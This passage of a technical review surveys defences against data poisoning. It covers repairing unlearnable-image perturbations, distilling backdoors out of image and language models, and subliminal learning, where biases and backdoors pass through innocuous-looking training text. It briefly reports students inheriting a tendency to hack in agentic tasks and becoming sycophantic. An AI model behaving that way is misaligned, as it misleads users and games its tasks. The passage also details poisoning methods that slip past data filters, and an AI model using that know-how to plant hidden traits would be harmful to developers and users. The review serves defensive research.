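A defender can also leave the stored images unchanged and make the false cue harder to use during training. UEraser, a method from 2023, creates several heavily distorted copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. A high loss suggests that the distortion has broken the pattern the network relied on. After an initial period, it trains on a single distorted copy of each image. The method needs no clean data.

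Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to improve on this by learning which distortions to use. Their method, GAA, trains a network on the perturbed images and then searches 17 or 18 operations, such as shearing and blurring, for the combinations that most raise the network's loss. GAA reached 80% accuracy against error-minimising noise, but the same learned distortions gave only 22% against autoregressive noise. UEraser's fixed distortions did better on all six perturbations tested, reaching 84% to 90%.

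UEraser's success depends on the length of training. Dang, Sura and Xiong trained for 200 passes over the data and reached 90% against SEP, while Wang, Hu and colleagues trained for 80 and reached only 25%. Other settings differed too, but a defender who trains only briefly with UEraser could wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

Starting from a pretrained network can also help, because it already recognises real objects and so needs the false cue less. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. With one older perturbation, TUE, the pretrained network reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 84% reached with clean images, while a network trained from scratch reached 11%. Pretraining helped less against error-minimising noise, where accuracy was 62%. Pretraining acts as side information, so the pretraining data must itself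 be free of the attack.

### Perturbations designed to resist repair

Two designs from 2026 aim to address weaknesses in the older perturbations. Zhu and colleagues' MI-UE is based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They found that perturbations generally do more harm when a network's features for the perturbed images share less mutual information with its features for the clean ones. MI-UE therefore makes the features of all perturbed images in a class as similar as possible, so that they carry little information about how the original images differ.

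MI-UE reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, the same as guessing. It also withstood adversarial training, which trains a network on images with the small alterations that most increase its errors. With alterations of up to 6 colour steps, accuracy was 46% for MI-UE and at least 77% for the nine older perturbations. The next table gives Zhu and colleagues' results for MI-UE against other repairs.

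| Perturbation | No repair | Image Shortcut Squeezing | AVATAR | Jiang and colleagues | D-VAE | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 82.7% | 89.2% | 92.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Error-minimising | 24.2% | 82.8% | 86.6% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Autoregressive | 17.4% | 82.8% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| Robust error-minimising | 22.9% | 82.6% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 86.4% | 69.6% |
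| MI-UE | 10.0% | 81.4% | 86.2% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 67.1% |

Four of the five repairs still recovered at least 81% from MI-UE. D-VAE is the most attractive option for a defender with no clean images, though simple compression is only a few points behind it on the hardest perturbation. UEraser did very well on some perturbations and poorly on others, including two that Dang, Sura and Xiong left out.

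AVATAR's scores are much higher here than in Wang, Hu and colleagues' tests, where it reached 27% against error-minimising noise. Their scores for AVATAR are identical to those for ECLIPSE's diffusion step alone, so they evidently ran AVATAR with the same diffusion model, trained on 2,000 images. The higher scores here may come from a diffusion model trained on far more clean data, though other settings could also explain the difference.

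The second design, BAIT, by Li, Xu and colleagues, targets pretrained networks. It repeatedly trains a pretrained network on correctly labelled perturbed images, then adjusts the perturbations until the network classifies a cat picture with the "dog" perturbation as "dog", overriding what it learned about cats in pretraining. BAIT held the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and to 27% after JPEG compression at quality 20.

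At quality 10, accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 74% for clean images compressed to the same quality. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that compression this strong visibly damages the pictures. That matters to someone who wants to look at them, but a defender who only needs a classifier would prefer 68% accuracy to 14%. Their main experiments do not include diffusion or autoencoder repairs, which may well do better.

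These repairs are also weak against perturbations that have no strict size limit. Wang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that ECLIPSE is less effective when the attacker blurs each class with its own filter, because the blurring can change an image by more than the added noise can mask. A visible backdoor trigger could remain after repair for the same reason.

### What proofs of unlearnability assume

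Owners want a guarantee that nobody can learn from their pictures, and Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) show in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* why good test results don't provide one. They took a network that was about 10% accurate after training on images with error-minimising noise, and fine-tuned it on clean images equal in number to 5% to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy rose to nearly 80%, although they allowed only small changes to the network's weights.

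They then looked for an upper limit on the accuracy that any learner could reach:

L = maximum, over all weights θ in a set Θ, of the accuracy of the network with weights θ on clean data.

The proof covers only networks close to a surrogate that the owner has trained. If Θ contained every possible setting of the weights, the limit would be useless, because some settings classify clean images very well whatever the training data. The weights must come from a Gaussian distribution whose centre lies within a distance η of the surrogate's weights, and the limit holds with high probability. The limit does not apply to someone who repairs the images, or starts from a different network, and ends up outside that region.

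Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, adjust images to raise an estimate of the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a distribution. This error can be above zero because some inputs could belong to more than one class. They estimate it by checking how often images with similar features have different labels, and they prove that, with small enough steps, the adjustments never lower the estimate.

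This guarantee is weak because the estimate depends on the network used to extract the features, and another network might still separate the classes. The estimate also describes the perturbed images, while the owner cares about accuracy on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 6% to 25%, but a network trained on the perturbed images misclassified 72% of clean test images. Most of that error must therefore have another cause, and a better training method might avoid it. Adversarial training did reduce the error to about 25%.

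No proof that perturbing images prevents learning can cover every learner unless it limits what else the learner can use. People can still recognise the objects in the perturbed pictures, so the information needed to identify them is still there. A learner can also ignore the protected pictures and train on similar ones from elsewhere.

### When only some images are perturbed

Networks still did well in the *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tests when half of the training images were clean. Those images lack the false cue, so the network has to learn what the objects look like to classify them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 whether the perturbed half then helps or hurts.

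| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All images clean | 95.1% |
| Clean half only | 91.2% |
| Clean half, other half with error-minimising noise | 92.5% |
| Clean half, other half with raised Bayes error | 69.7% |
| All images with error-minimising noise | 20.5% |
| All images with raised Bayes error | 28.1% |

The half of the images perturbed with error-minimising noise was slightly useful for training even without repair. An owner who protects only some of the pictures in a large collection therefore gets little protection and may help the resulting model.

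A model trained on the clean half plus images altered with Zhang, Sun and colleagues' own perturbation scored more than 20 points lower than one trained on the clean half alone. The perturbation moves each image's features towards those of other classes, so the perturbed images act more like wrongly labelled ones and contradict the clean half. A defender who faces this kind of perturbation and knows which images are clean should train on those alone unless a repair makes the others useful. The defender can test a repair by training one model with the repaired images and one without, then comparing the two on trusted images that neither has seen.

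## Removing hidden triggers from a model already trained on the data

A defender who cannot clean the data can still repair the model trained on it. A backdoor is inactive on inputs without the trigger, so a student model trained to copy the original model's outputs on only those inputs may learn the normal task without the backdoor.

In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) distilled each of ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models into a new student model using 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The backdoors did not carry over to the students.

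Distillation leaves the backdoor in place if the student starts as a copy of the backdoored model, because the copy already gives the same answers as its teacher and training has almost nothing to correct. In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that plain distillation into a copy of a poisoned language model reduced average attack success only from 96% to 93%. A repair that starts from the poisoned weights therefore has to change something else, such as the teacher, some of the weights or the training loss.

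### Neural Attention Distillation

The best-known method changes the teacher. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, assume that the defender has clean, labelled images equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. The method, NAD, has four steps:

1. Copy the backdoored network and train the copy for ten more passes on the clean images. This fine-tuned copy is the teacher.
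2. Take the original backdoored network as the student. Show both networks the same clean images and compute an attention map for each at three depths. The map records how strongly each part of the image activates the network.
3. Train the student to label the clean images correctly and to match the teacher's maps.
4. Stop when accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves, usually after about five passes.

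Each layer's output consists of many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers. The attention map A adds up the squares of all the channels at each position. If two channels have the values 1 and 2 at some position, the map has the value 1² + 2² = 5 there. The loss is

classification loss + β · Σ ‖ A(T)/‖A(T)‖ − A(S)/‖A(S)‖ ‖,

where T and S are the teacher's and student's outputs at one depth, the sum runs over the three depths, and β sets the weight of the matching. Dividing each map by its own length means that only its pattern counts, not its overall strength.

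Matching the maps works far better than matching the channels one by one. Against a small checkerboard trigger, the attack still succeeded 98.4% of the time after channel-by-channel matching, compared with 3.8% after matching the maps. Li and colleagues argue that clean images barely activate the channels that respond to the trigger, and that matching the summed map can correct these channels even when they are inactive. This can only be part of the explanation, because a sum of squares provides no correction to a channel whose output is exactly zero.

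Across six attacks, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) reduced average attack success from 99.0% to 7.2% and average accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 37.4%. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, NAD left attack success at 35.9%, and with 20% it left almost none.

A defender with 2,500 clean images could also discard the poisoned model and train a new one. In these tests, a network trained from scratch on those images was about 61% accurate, while the repaired network was about 81% accurate. The poisoned model is worth keeping because it was trained on 20 times as many images.

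Step 4 matters because the fine-tuned teacher still has part of the backdoor, and a student that trains for too long can copy it. Running the whole procedure several times did not help, and sometimes raised attack success by about 2 points.

The defender also has to choose β without knowing the trigger. A larger β weakens the backdoor but eventually ruins the model, which lost more than half of its accuracy at a value of 50,000. Li and colleagues suggest raising β until clean accuracy reaches the lowest acceptable level. In their experiments they set β separately for each attack, which a real defender could not do, so the 7.2% may be optimistic.

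Several later methods build on NAD. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) also match the relations between different attention maps, and report lower attack success than NAD against six attacks. *NBA* (2024) aligns the behaviour of the two networks' neurons, again with 5% clean data. *MBTSAD* (2025) applies attention distillation to the language model BERT, but assumes the defender has 20% of the clean training data.

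### Repairs that need no labels or no data

In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) use the backdoored model as the teacher, so their clean images need no labels. They copy the model and replace some of the copy's weights with random values, from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in the last large blocks, to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. They then train the copy to match the original's soft labels on the clean images.

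With 2,500 unlabelled images, this method reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 3.7%, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. On traffic signs, attack success fell to 0.5%. Increasing the share replaced from layer to layer made little difference on CIFAR-10, where replacing the same share in every layer gave 3.9% attack success and 91.4% accuracy. Concentrating the replacement in the early layers reduced accuracy to 86.3%.

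Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, use no data at all. One small network generates images on which the teacher and the student disagree as much as possible. A second network generates the small patch that most changes the student's answer. The student starts as a copy of the teacher and minimises

|T(x) − S(x)| + 0.1 · |S(x) − S(x + p)|,

where x is a generated image, p is a generated patch, and T and S are the two models' scores. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher, backdoor included. The second makes the student ignore small patches, and so removes the backdoor.

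Average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.3% to 1.6%, while accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 94.3%. The repair took about six hours on one graphics card. However, the triggers in this comparison were square patches of at most 5 by 5 pixels, the size the patch generator produces. A faint pattern spread over the whole image fits the second term less well.

### Language models

Many users adapt a large language model by training only a small set of added weights, most often with LoRA. This takes little compute but leaves backdoors in place. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) first train a small teacher model, BERT, with 110 million parameters, on clean data for the task. They then use LoRA to train a poisoned model with 7 or 8 billion parameters to give the correct labels and match the teacher's outputs and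 internal features.

In one test, LLaMA3 classified film-review sentences as positive or negative, and the trigger was a rare string of letters. After ordinary LoRA training on clean data, the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time. With the clean teacher, its success rate fell to 2.2% and accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

Most of the drop in attack success came from matching internal features. In a test with a fixed sentence as the trigger, adding only output matching to ordinary training left attack success at 84.3%, while adding only feature matching left it at 5.4%. The poisoned model already gives good answers on clean text, so training it to copy another model's answers changes it little.

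The method was weaker when the trigger was a sentence structure. On news articles in four classes, attack success was still 16% to 47% after the repair. The method also needs a clean training set for the task, such as 8,000 news articles. A defender with that much clean data and a trusted version of the large model could train the trusted version instead.

Wu and colleagues need only a few hundred clean examples because they also find and use some of the poison:

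1. Copy the poisoned model and train the copy on clean examples with deliberately wrong labels, while keeping it close to the original in other respects. The copy forgets the normal task but largely keeps the backdoor.
2. Run both models on the training set. If their predicted probabilities differ by less than 0.1 on average, the example is probably poisoned.
3. Train a second copy to match the original model on clean examples and to move away from it on the suspected poisons, alternating between the two.

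With 320 clean examples per class and 32 suspected poisoned examples, average attack success against BERT on the film reviews fell from 96.0% to 1.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. The clean examples can come from a different source. For a model that detects offensive posts, attack success was 1.0% with clean text from another hate-speech dataset and 1.5% with text written by GPT-4o.

### How much poison these tests used

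None of the following tests used a mostly poisoned training set. Li and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10% of the training set, and Wu and colleagues tested 5% and 10%. Pang and colleagues used 10% for attacks that change labels. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned examples, which was one in eight for the news articles. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a benchmark, covers 16 repair methods in 122,236 experiments at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

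Individual classes were heavily poisoned, though. If an attacker adds a trigger to 10% of CIFAR-10, chosen evenly from all classes, and relabels those images as one class, that class ends up with 5,000 poisoned images and 4,500 clean ones. Clean-label attacks concentrate the poison further, so that poisoning 8% of the dataset means poisoning 80% of the target class.

NAD reduced the success rates of two such clean-label attacks to 9.2% and 2.5%, and Pang and colleagues reduced those of similar attacks to 1.8% and 0.9%. Outlier filters can delete the clean images in a class like this, but these repairs don't need to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

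Whether a model trained on mostly poisoned data is worth repairing depends mainly on how well it learned the normal task. With 90% of CIFAR-10's training images poisoned, the model would still have 5,000 clean images to learn from and might be worth repairing. But if every training image carried the trigger and the attacker's label, the model would have no normal behaviour to preserve.

Heavy poisoning would make the search for poisoned examples in *BeDKD* easier. In the film-review tests, the search missed about 21% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the clean ones. If these rates stayed the same, 39% of the flagged examples would be poisoned with 1% of the data poisoned, 87% with 10%, and over 99% with 80%.

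### Suppressing the behaviour before distilling

Repairing a model may only suppress its backdoor, in which case a little further training on leftover poisoned data could bring it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, but for unwanted abilities instead of backdoors. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove.

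They first trained the bilingual model to copy the outputs of a model trained only on English, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained it on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept some knowledge of Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

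A real defender has no English-only model to copy. The practical method, called UNDO, therefore creates a substitute:

1. **Suppress.** Train the model to give uninformative answers on Korean while keeping its English. This takes labelled examples equal to about 0.01% of the training data.
2. **Damage.** Make a copy and mix its weights with random ones:

   new weights = (1 − μ) · suppressed weights + 0.1μ · random weights.

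3. **Distil.** Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs on unlabelled training data.

A larger μ leaves less of the old weights in place, so the copy needs more computation to recover but is also slower to relearn Korean. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also doesn't require labeling the whole training set.

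Half of the training data here was unwanted, far more than in the backdoor tests. But Lee and colleagues knew what they wanted to remove and had examples of it. A defender facing an unknown trigger would first have to find some poisoned examples, perhaps with the search in *BeDKD*.

The result also depends on how well the first step, suppression, works. In a test that aimed to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division, one suppression method left accuracy at 80% on the skills to keep and 1.3% on the skills to remove. Another method left 62% and 6.8%, and distillation worked less well after it.

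### When the backdoor reaches the student

Distillation is much riskier without real, clean inputs. Hong and colleagues also distilled their ten backdoored models with three methods that use no original training data. Depending on the method, three to eight of the backdoors had a success rate above 90% in the student model.

Two of the methods generate images on which the teacher and student disagree. The student starts without the backdoor, so the two disagree strongly on any image that resembles the trigger, and the generator can start producing such images. The generator in *DHBE* has the same risk, so its loss needs the second term. The third method uses patches cut from a single photograph, with no generator and no trigger. Some backdoors still transferred to the student, apparently because the teacher's soft labels on such unusual images contain traces of them.

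Hong and colleagues detect triggered images by shuffling the channels in the teacher's last few layers. Shuffling usually changes the prediction for a clean image, which depends on many channels, but it often leaves the prediction for a triggered image unchanged, because a trigger relies on only a few. A score based on this difference separated triggered images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.98.

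Real photographs can activate a backdoor too if they contain something like the trigger. When Pang and colleagues replaced their clean CIFAR-10 images with general web photographs, a trigger made of faint random noise still had a success rate of 61.8%, compared with 4.9% when they used the CIFAR-10 images. They suspect that some of the photographs contain similar noise. When they used traffic signs instead, a trigger that slightly warps the picture had a success rate of 83.9%, compared with 9.9% with the CIFAR-10 images. A larger and more varied collection of photographs worked better on average, but clean images of the same kind as the training data are still the safest choice.

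Some attackers design backdoors to survive distillation by tying the trigger to internal features that the student will copy along with the normal ones. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed that such a backdoor persisted after they uploaded a model to the sharing site Hugging Face, downloaded it from another account and distilled its features. They noticed that the features of backdoored models vary more than those of clean ones. Reducing this variance during distillation cut attack success by 85% on average.

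These attacks may be more fragile than they appear. *BackWeak* (2025) argues that many of them succeed largely because their triggers are strong enough to fool a model by themselves. Its own attack, which uses weak triggers, survived ordinary distillation but not NAD. Ma and colleagues backdoored students even when the teacher was clean, by poisoning the inputs to distillation.

### How the repairs compare

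The table shows average attack success after repair in four sets of tests, all on CIFAR-10 except for one traffic-sign attack in the first column. Fine-pruning removes units that clean images rarely activate and then fine-tunes the model. Adversarial neuron pruning removes units that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances. Mode connectivity repair searches for a clean model on a path between two backdoored ones.

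| Repair | Li and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 97.2% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.4% | 21.3% | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 67.0% | 22.6% | 30.6% | 52.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | not tested | 1.6% | not tested | 32.8% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 25.6% | 3.0% | 2.7% | not shown |
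| NAD | 7.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% | not shown |

NAD beat fine-tuning and fine-pruning in all three sets of tests that included it. It reduced accuracy by 0.9 points in the tests by Pang and colleagues, but by 4.3 points in those by Yan and colleagues, who think the original networks were too weak to show the full loss. Some other methods removed more of the backdoor but reduced accuracy further. Mode connectivity repair, for example, reduced it by 5 points in the second column.

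The same repair can also give opposite results in different papers. When the trigger was a noise pattern blended into the whole image, adversarial neuron pruning left the attack with a 0.9% success rate in one set of tests and 84.9% in another, although both used similar networks and poisoned 10% of the training data. After fine-tuning, the rates were 5.2% and 96.1%. Training settings evidently matter as much as the choice of method, so a ranking from a single paper is weak evidence of which method works best.

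Averages also hide failures that an attacker could exploit. In tests by Pang and colleagues, NAD left one clean-label attack with a 52.7% success rate on CIFAR-10 and another with a 96.6% success rate on traffic signs. Abbasi and colleagues report in their survey that many classical defences work against a fixed patch but are less effective when the trigger changes with each image or when the attacker has altered the model's weights directly.

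The defender cannot measure attack success without the trigger, so it is safest to choose settings strong enough for the trigger that is hardest to remove. Yan and colleagues found that at such settings, NAD and fine-pruning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10 points.

Results varied more for text in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. On the film reviews, fine-tuning left average attack success at 66.5%, and three defences that filter the text or split the training data left it at 60% to 81%. The small clean teacher left it at 27.3%, and *BeDKD* at 1.8%. The small teacher did much better on news articles, with attack success at 3.3%.

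## Language-model training text that carries a bias no single sample shows

Distillation can repair a poisoned model if the teacher is clean, but it can also pass a biased teacher's bias to a clean student, even through text that looks harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an example called subliminal learning, in which a student trained only on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for owls can acquire the same preference.

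Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use a typical set-up in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The student is a copy of the teacher's model without the biasing instruction. It trains on 10,000 sequences that a program has filtered to remove any visible reference to the trait. The researchers then ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the teacher's favourite.

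*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to hack in an agentic task also passed from teacher to student, as preferences can, although small changes to the set-up could prevent the transfer.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

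Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖².

This is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers can therefore also bring its outputs about owls closer to the teacher's. If the student had started from other weights, its J would be different and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The argument shows that transfer is helped when the teacher and student start from the same weights, but not that transfer requires this. It also assumes that the bias is in the teacher's weights, while many experiments bias the teacher with an instruction, which leaves its weights unchanged.

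In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the student and teacher need to have in common. They used number sequences and small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median rise in probability in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
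|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row contains far more successful runs than chance would produce, so transfer does not require a shared start. But transfer between different models was usually weak, and the strongest Pythia cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

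Soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for each next word, transmit the bias more easily than sampled text does. When Tang and colleagues trained students on soft labels, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In another test with soft labels, a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. A defender who distrusts a teacher should therefore be especially wary of its soft labels.

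Researchers disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained, and that it depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in training but only 13% of the time with an empty one. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did find one in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

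Changing the training method is therefore an unreliable defence. A dataset that seems harmless with one training recipe may also be harmful with another. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), two Llama models hardly changed after ordinary training on biased numbers, but acquired the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt.

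### Ordinary text and the failure of filters

Number sequences are unusual training data. For Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues instead used a biased teacher's answers to instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000. The bias passed to four student models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target.

Three other students acquired the bias. After training on pro-Reagan data, Qwen3 named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers, Llama 3.1 in 74% and Gemma 4 in 6%. Students trained on clean answers never named him as their favourite.

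This may not strictly be subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, which describes an earlier version of the attack, acknowledges that answers to open-ended questions still contain associations with the target. These associations are often hidden in reasonable answers.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences on the data, including a baseline that deleted a random tenth of it. One filter compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and another used a language model as a judge. Each had a basic and an informed version. The informed word filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, and the informed judge was told the target, the method and the teacher. The table shows the share of biased answers that each filter flagged.

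| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Informed word filter | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Informed judge | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

The same kinds of filter worked well on other kinds of poisoned data. Both basic versions caught every poisoned sample in a standard backdoor dataset. An informed judge also caught all 1,035 answers that used a secret code and flagged none of the ordinary answers mixed in with them.

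The basic judge flagged 7.8% of the answers in the clean data, more than in any of the biased datasets. The biased datasets had already passed through a similar judge, which helps explain the difference. A low number of flags is therefore no evidence that a dataset is clean.

The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after three of the defences. In the rewriting defence, another model paraphrased every answer.

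| Student | Target | Random tenth deleted | Informed judge | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
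| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The average was 58% after random deletion, 51% after the informed judge and 36% after rewriting. Rewriting was the most effective of the three, but it left a substantial bias in most cases.

The increase for the United Kingdom in the last row may be due to chance. Each score comes from about 50 questions, so the rise from 36% to 52% is only eight answers. A looser score that also accepts related answers fell from 52% to 40%. The fall for Reagan in GPT-4.1 Mini, from about 39 answers to 12, is too large to be explained by chance.

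Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean answers and of all four biases, which a real defender would not have. It chose the correct class out of five about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing every answer it did not label clean reduced the rate for Stalin to 0% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but left it at 34% for Catholicism, 56% for Reagan and 36% for the United Kingdom. Individual answers contain some evidence of the bias, but usually too little to classify them correctly.

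### When the share matters and when the count does

Draganov and colleagues also tested mixtures of biased and clean answers with Gemma 3 and the Catholicism target. A set with 2,000 biased and 3,000 clean answers had the same effect as one with 4,000 biased and 6,000 clean. The effect depended on the share of biased answers, which was 40% in both sets, rather than their number.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the opposite for backdoors. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger that made the models produce gibberish. The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents at every size, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

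Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger produced the same pattern. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Both results can hold because clean data contradicts a general bias but not a hidden trigger. Suppose a model learns only how often each kind of answer follows each kind of prompt. If 40% of the answers to ordinary questions are biased, it will give biased answers 40% of the time, whether the dataset has 5,000 examples or 10,000. Adding clean answers lowers that rate.

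When an attack uses a trigger, the only relevant prompts are those that contain it. If all 250 documents with the trigger continue with gibberish, the rate of gibberish after the trigger is 100%, however much other text the training set contains. The number of these documents matters because the model needs enough examples to learn the pattern, but clean documents without the trigger provide no evidence against it.

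This explanation fits the evidence, though neither group tested it directly. General biases probably require a minimum number of examples too. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

Draganov and colleagues also made a version of their attack in which prompts about Reagan trigger a preference for Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 examples were clean, and it survived both the informed judge and rewriting. If the explanation above is right, adding more clean text would be less effective against this version than against the general bias.

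### What carries the bias

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose that many weak signals add up. Their theory treats the log-probability of an answer r to a prompt p, under a system prompt s, as the product of two vectors:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s).

One vector depends on the training example and the other on the system prompt. To measure how strongly an example favours a trait, they use a system prompt that describes the trait and calculate

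score = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p).

An example's score is positive if the instruction makes its answer more likely. Most examples have nothing to do with the trait, but their scores are still slightly above or below zero. Training on many examples with slightly positive scores can bring out the trait.

Filters struggle with this bias because each answer carries almost no evidence of it. Suppose the average score is 0.01, so a typical answer is only 1% more likely with the instruction than without it. A set of 10,000 independent answers would then have a total score of 100, making the whole set e^100, or about 10^43, times more likely with the instruction. Deleting the few hundred most suspicious answers would barely change this total, but a test of the whole dataset could easily detect the bias if the defender knew which instruction to test.

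The theory also means a poisoner doesn't have to write anything. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected the highest-scoring examples from existing preference data, which consists of pairs of a better and a worse answer. Models trained on the selected pairs showed the chosen behaviour, such as replying in Spanish, and the effect transferred between model families. Hu and colleagues used the same method to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, which made student models more sycophantic when they were trained on them. Checking the source of each example would not reveal this attack, because the bias comes from the selection.

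In principle, a defender who suspects a particular trait could calculate the same scores and remove enough high-scoring examples to bring the average back to zero. The remaining data would still be usable, but the defender would have to repeat the procedure for every suspected trait.

Blank and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for number sequences. They measured the average difference between a model's internal activations with the biasing instruction and with a neutral one. Adding this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations shifts the model's behaviour towards the trait. Students trained on the teacher's numbers learned a very similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented almost all the transfer.

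If this is right, a defender could remove the bias from the trained student instead of from the data. When Blank and colleagues reset the student's activations along the learned direction to those of the original model, over half of the biased behaviour disappeared. This repair requires the original model and leaves some of the bias in place. A defender could also train a different model on the data, because models represent the same concept in different ways and a vector from one usually has little meaning in another.

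Neither option is safe for ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues used a steering vector to write biased answers and did not remove even the obvious references to the target. Their usual measure of the bias still stayed below 20% in most students, lower than with a hidden instruction. They suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subject matter during their original training, so subtle word choices can influence a different model too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites other work that also attributes the transfer between models to subtle traces of meaning in the text.

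One interpretation, from MIT lecture notes, is that such effects amplify tendencies a model already has. This fits a test by Draganov and colleagues covering 30 public figures, in which the bias was somewhat easier to plant for people the student model already favoured. The relationship was much less clear in the largest of their three models.

### Diluting, tracing and replacing the text

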